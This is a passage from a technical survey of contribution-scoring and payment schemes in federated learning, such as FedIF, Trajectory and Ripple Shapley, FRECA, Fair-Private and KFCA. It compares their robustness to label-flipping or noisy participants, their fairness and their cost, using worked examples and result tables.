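The next table shows the shared model's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each score the server used to weight the updates. Ten of the 100 participants trained in each round.

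| Corruption | FedAvg | Shapley-based weights | FedIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| 50% of participants, each with 50–60% of labels flipped | 54.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| 70% of participants, each with 70–80% of labels flipped | 44.3 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
| 60% of participants add strong noise to their updates | 36.7 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| 70% of participants, each with 70–80% adversarial samples | 56.0 | 57.0 | 55.0 |

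FedIF protected the model well against wrong labels and noisy updates, but not against adversarial samples, which hardly change an update's direction. The Shapley-based method did better than FedIF in some tests on Fashion-MNIST. With 60 to 70 per cent of labels flipped at 60 per cent of participants, it reached 87.3 per cent accuracy and FedIF reached 85.9. But FedIF was much faster, adding about 0.2 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 92 seconds for the Shapley-based method.

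A score that protects the model may still be a poor basis for payment. Early in training, random labels mostly shorten a participant's expected update without changing its direction. Dividing the update by its length removes this difference, so a participant with many noisy examples could score almost as well as one with clean labels. Rescaling the scores also gives one participant a 0 and another a 1 in every round, even if all the updates are about equally good.

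The running scores also start at zero. With $\gamma = 0.3$, a participant that always earned the top mark would have a score of 0.30 after one selection, 0.66 after three and 0.97 after ten. Payments in the early rounds would therefore partly reflect how often the server had picked each participant.

### Following the training path

*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* keeps the Shapley value but changes the utility function. In each round the server trains a copy of the shared model on its own validation data, which gives it a reference update $u_{\text{val}}$. A coalition's utility depends on how close its average update $u_S$ comes to this reference:

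$$v(S) = \frac{1}{1 + \|u_S - u_{\text{val}}\|^2 / \|u_{\text{val}}\|^2}$$

A perfect match has a utility of 1, and the empty coalition, whose update is zero, has a utility of ½. The server adds up the Shapley values over the rounds and replaces negative totals with zero. Evaluating a coalition takes only a distance calculation, not a test of a recombined model.

Contribution scores can depend heavily on the validation data. Suppose Hospital A has common cases and sends the update (1, 0), while Hospital C has rare cases and sends (0, 1). If the server's validation data contain only common cases, the reference might be (1, 0). The utilities are then 1 for A alone, 1/3 for C alone and 2/3 for both, so A's Shapley value is 0.42 and C's is −0.25. If the validation data give both kinds of case equal weight, the reference might be (½, ½). Each hospital alone then has a utility of ½, both together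 have a utility of 1, and each scores 0.25. C gets no reward in the first case and half the reward in the second.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, 500 validation images and 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. Either 20 or 50 participants were malicious and trained on data whose labels were shifted to another class in a fixed cycle. The method produced a more accurate final model than FedAvg, leave-one-out or a cosine score. It gave all the malicious participants zero weight when there were 20, and still suppressed them when there were 50.

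It also gave zero weight to many honest participants with unusual mixes of classes. Leave-one-out produced a less accurate model, but it gave malicious participants small weights and most honest ones appreciable weights, so it might have been the fairer basis for payment. The cosine score was the worst at telling the groups apart and gave its largest weight to a malicious participant.

These methods credit an update for its effect in its own round. In 2026, Zeng, Tian and colleagues, in *Ripple Shapley*, added its effect on later rounds. A participant's score combines a "drop" term, which measures how much its training examples improve the validation loss immediately, and a "ripple" term for what follows. A small change to the model in one round becomes, in the next,

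$$(I - \eta H) \times \text{change}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. In a direction with curvature $h$, a fraction $(1-\eta h)^r$ of the change remains after $r$ further rounds. If $\eta h$ is 0.2, only 11 per cent remains after ten rounds. If it is 0.01, 90 per cent remains. Later training therefore quickly corrects changes in steep directions, while changes in flat directions last. The full matrix would be far too large for a deep network, so Zeng and colleagues keep only the 20 directions with the strongest curvature in each round.

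The ripple term adds up the effects over a fixed number of later rounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest 20, so an improvement that never faded would count about 20 times, while one made in the last round would count once. Two participants with identical data can therefore earn different amounts if one joins early and the other late. Zeng and colleagues intend this and compare it to the advantage of entering a market first, though a hospital that was invited late might consider it unfair.

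They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with unbalanced classes, degraded images and images from classes outside the task. The scores determined half of each participant's weight in the shared model. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of the alternatives in nearly all tests, and with images from outside the task it was more than 10 per cent higher on average. But some competing methods turned scores into weights in their own ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the scores. A run of 100 rounds took 985 seconds, compared with 481 for ordinary training and between 4,532 and 61,438 for three Shapley-based methods.

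Participants calculate the drop term themselves, and the method lets them use local validation data. This would be a serious weakness in practice, because a hospital that mislabelled its validation scans in the same way as its training scans would record its own errors as improvements.

### Comparing updates with one another

A server that sees individual updates but has no test data can still look for a consensus. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, do this in a method called FRECA. It estimates a consensus update $u^*$ as a weighted average, with more weight for updates that lie close to it:

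$$u^* = \sum_i a_i u_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{1/\|u_i - u^*\|}{\sum_j 1/\|u_j - u^*\|}$$

Each formula depends on the other, so the server alternates between them until the values settle. In this form, the procedure is Weiszfeld's algorithm for finding the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. A single extreme update barely moves the geometric median.

The weight $a_i$ is the participant's performance score. In tests with eight participants, an attacker that multiplied its model's parameters by a factor such as ten received a weight near zero. FRECA took 1.5 seconds per round, compared with 18 for leave-one-out and 292 for the Shapley value. The attackers exaggerated their updates instead of training on wrong labels, so these tests don't show how FRECA handles label noise.

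Relying on consensus hurts participants with rare data. In the earlier example, four hospitals sent the same update and the fifth, with rare cases, sent one at right angles to it. When more than half the updates coincide, the geometric median is that shared update. The fifth hospital would therefore get no weight, whereas the cosine score gave it 0.24.

One of Zhang and colleagues' own tests also supports this. Six participants each had images from one class, and two had images from two classes, with the same number of images per class. Those two had twice as much data and more variety, yet they received lower weights. Zhang and colleagues correctly treat this as a success at recognising outliers, but a payment scheme based on these weights would penalise the participants with the most data.

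FRECA also calculates a "net contribution", which rises as the product of a participant's weight and its distance from the consensus falls. With the settings used in the experiments, weight is inversely proportional to distance, so all participants have the same net contribution once the procedure has converged. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a weighting that uses the negative logarithm of a participant's share of the total distance, but this can reward outliers. If one of three participants accounts for 90 per cent of the distance and the other two for 5 per cent each, the outlier gets 44 per cent of the credit.

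### Scoring behind secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can test the shared model only before and after each round. A participant can do a little more. It can add its own update to the old model, or subtract it from the new one. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues combine these tests in a score called Fair-Private:

$$\alpha_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr) + \bigl(v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

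This averages what participant $i$ adds when it joins last and when it joins first. The server then rescales the scores so they add up to $v(N)$. In the three-participant example, A and B each get (10 + 50)/2 = 30 and C gets (40 + 10)/2 = 25. After rescaling, the scores are 35.3, 35.3 and 29.4, very close to the Shapley values of 35, 35 and 30.

The approximation also worked well in experiments with nine participants who held different mixes of classes. On four image datasets, its rank correlation with the Shapley value computed with full retraining was between 0.83 and 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. The work required grows only in proportion to the number of participants. But every participant needs the test set, which makes it easier to tailor an update to that set. Each participant also reports the results that determine its own score.

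A second score, Everybody-Else, avoids this self-assessment. Each participant $j$ reports

$$t_j = \bigl[v(N) - v(\{j\})\bigr] + \bigl[v(N \setminus \{j\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

which describes how well the others do. Participant $i$'s score is the sum of everyone else's reports, divided by $2(n-1)^2$ and then rescaled to add up to $v(N)$. Participant $i$ belongs to all the groups that the others describe, so a high total suggests that $i$ is valuable.

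The two scores are closely related. Since $t_j = 2[v(N) - v(\varnothing)] - 2\alpha_j$, the Everybody-Else score before rescaling is

$$\text{constant} + \frac{\alpha_i}{(n-1)^2}$$

If everyone is honest, both scores rank the participants in the same order, but the differences are much smaller under Everybody-Else. Suppose nine participants share $10,000 and their $\alpha_i$ add up to the total improvement. The average payment is $1,111, but a participant that contributes nothing still receives $1,094, and one that contributes twice the average receives only $1,128. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that useless participants get paid, but consider this a small drawback in a method that resists manipulation, since free riders can disguise themselves anyway.

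The resistance is limited when participants share a fixed pot, because a participant can lower everyone else's scores even though it can't change its own before rescaling. If one of nine equal participants reported $t_j = 0$, its payment would rise from $1,111 to $1,250, a much larger gain than it could make by doubling its contribution. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest detecting unusual reports or replacing the sum with a median.

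They also tested both scores with graded label noise. Nine participants had similar data, and the probability that a label was random rose in equal steps from 0 per cent for the first participant to 100 per cent for the last. The server weighted the updates by the scores for ten rounds. On CIFAR-10 and on ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion images, both scores led to a lower loss than equal weights, cosine scores or leave-one-out. Both scores did almost as well as the multi-round Shapley value, which needs individual updates.

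This is more encouraging than the graded-noise experiment by Pejo and colleagues, in which GTG-Shapley couldn't separate clean labels from random ones. Both results can be right, because weights that are only slightly better than chance can still improve a model over several rounds. The server also shifted the scores so that the lowest was zero before using them as weights. This restores the differences that Everybody-Else compresses, whereas payments based on the unshifted scores would be nearly equal.

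In another test, one of the nine participants flipped its labels. Both scores ranked that participant last almost as often as the multi-round Shapley value did, and more often than leave-one-out or the cosine score did.

### Paying for agreement between predictions

Peer prediction can reward participants without a labelled test set or access to their updates. In the method that *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* proposes, KFCA for short, participants label a shared set of unlabelled examples with their own models. The server pays two participants when their labels match, then subtracts a payment for matches that would occur by chance:

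$$\text{payment} = \mathbf{1}[r_1^{b} = r_2^{b}] - \mathbf{1}[r_1^{p} = r_2^{q}]$$

Here $r_1^{b}$ and $r_2^{b}$ are the two participants' labels for the same example $b$, while $r_1^{p}$ and $r_2^{q}$ are their labels for two different examples. Each bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't.

For example, two hospitals both label scan 1 as a tumour, which earns each of them one point. The server then compares the first hospital's label for scan 2, "tumour", with the second hospital's label for scan 3, "healthy". These don't match, so each hospital keeps its point. If the second hospital had also labelled scan 3 as a tumour, the server would have deducted one point, leaving a payment of zero. A hospital that labels everything "healthy" matches its partner equally often in both comparisons, so its expected payment is zero.

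Suppose there are two equally common classes and the participants make independent errors at rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, regardless of the class. The expected payment is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2\varepsilon_1)(1 - 2\varepsilon_2)$$

With a partner that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a participant with a 5 per cent error rate earns 0.36 on average, one with a 25 per cent error rate earns 0.20, and one that guesses earns nothing. If the participant with the 5 per cent error rate swapped all its labels, its average payment would be −0.36. The payment therefore depends strongly on the quality of the predictions, but less directly on the quality of the training labels, since a model can learn to predict well from somewhat noisy data.

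The theorem behind KFCA requires that honest participants choose the same label more often than chance would predict, and choose each pair of different labels less often. Reporting one's actual predictions then gives the highest expected payment. The only other strategy that pays as much is for everyone to rename the labels in the same way, which an honest majority rules out. For two equally common classes with symmetric errors, honesty is strictly best as long as fewer than half the participants are malicious.

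The payment formula shows why one half is the limit. If a share $m$ of a participant's potential partners swap their labels but are otherwise equally accurate, the expected payment for honesty is multiplied by $1 - 2m$. When 40 per cent of partners swap, the payment is still positive but 80 per cent lower. At 50 per cent it is zero, and above that a participant can expect to earn more by swapping labels than by being honest.

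The theorem is about rewarding honest reports, which may still be wrong, and it assumes that participants make errors independently. In the earlier example of four hospitals with the same faulty labelling software, suppose their models all make the same mistakes on 20 per cent of scans and the fifth hospital's model makes none. The four always agree with one another, so each earns 0.45 on average, while the fifth earns 0.30 despite its perfect predictions. Participants with rare expertise face a similar problem when their partners all miss the rare cases.

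Another version needs no shared examples. It treats each model parameter as a question with two answers, "increase" or "decrease", and compares the signs of the participants' updates. This requires the server to see each participant's signs. The theory also assumes that the questions are independent, which the parameters of a neural network are not. A participant that could predict the next aggregate, as in the ACE attack, might also collect payments without training on useful data.

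In MNIST tests that included label noise and feature noise, KFCA's rewards were closer on average to exact Shapley values than those from ordinary correlated agreement. They also took far less time to compute than Shapley estimates. In a circuit-board inspection project with five participants and 672 images, the sign-based version gave a lower reward to the participant with low-quality data. When participants adapted language models to finance, medicine, code and general text, honest updates earned the most, free riders earned about zero and reversed updates earned strongly negative amounts. Reversed updates are easy to recognise, so this result does not show how well the rewards distinguish 10 per cent wrong labels from 20 per cent.

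### Accuracy, robustness and cost

Wang and colleagues' 2024 comparison illustrates the trade-offs. The table translates their ratings, from one plus sign to three, into words. The least core is a set of scores chosen so that no coalition receives much less than it could achieve on its own.

| Score | Accuracy | Robustness to bad data | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the participant's own model | Low | High | High |
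| Leave-one-out | Low | Low | Medium |
| Least core | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Shapley value | High | Low | Low |
| CTFL | High | High | High |

Testing each participant's own model reveals bad labels because nobody else's data can compensate for them, but it doesn't measure the value of complementary data. The Shapley value accounts for complementary data but is slow to compute. Even with sampling, the calculation took more than ten hours in some tests and did not finish within a day on the largest dataset.

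Later tests qualify the low robustness ratings. In 2026, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared five scores and found that the multi-round Shapley value was the best at spotting a label-flipping participant. Leave-one-out also separated malicious from honest participants well in the trajectory experiments. In addition, the ratings come from the inventors of CTFL and apply to tabular data, not images.

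No method in the final table removes all the random variation between training runs, so repeated runs or Banzhaf weights may still be useful with the methods that test coalitions.

| Method | What it needs | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFL | Labelled test cases, a rule-based model and a rule list for every training record | Credit for mislabelled records | Forged rule lists, faulty test cases |
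| FedIF | Trusted validation data and individual updates | Credit for updates that point the wrong way, distortion from very large updates | Adversarial samples, exaggerated small differences, luck in early selection |
| Trajectory Shapley value | Trusted validation data and individual updates | Credit for consistently wrong labels | Low scores for honest data that the validation set underrepresents |
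| Ripple Shapley | Validation data, curvature estimates and participants' own measurements | Neglect of an update's later effects | False self-reports, dependence on when a participant joins |
| FRECA | Individual updates | Influence of a few extreme updates | Errors that the majority shares, low scores for rare data |
| Fair-Private | A test set that all participants can use | Leave-one-out's neglect of what participants achieve alone | False self-reports, faulty test cases |
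| Everybody-Else | A test set that all participants can use | Direct inflation of one's own score | Nearly equal pay for unequal contributions, false reports that lower others' scores |
| KFCA | Predictions on shared unlabelled examples, or the signs of individual updates | Rewards for guessing or swapping labels | Errors that the majority shares, low pay for rare expertise |
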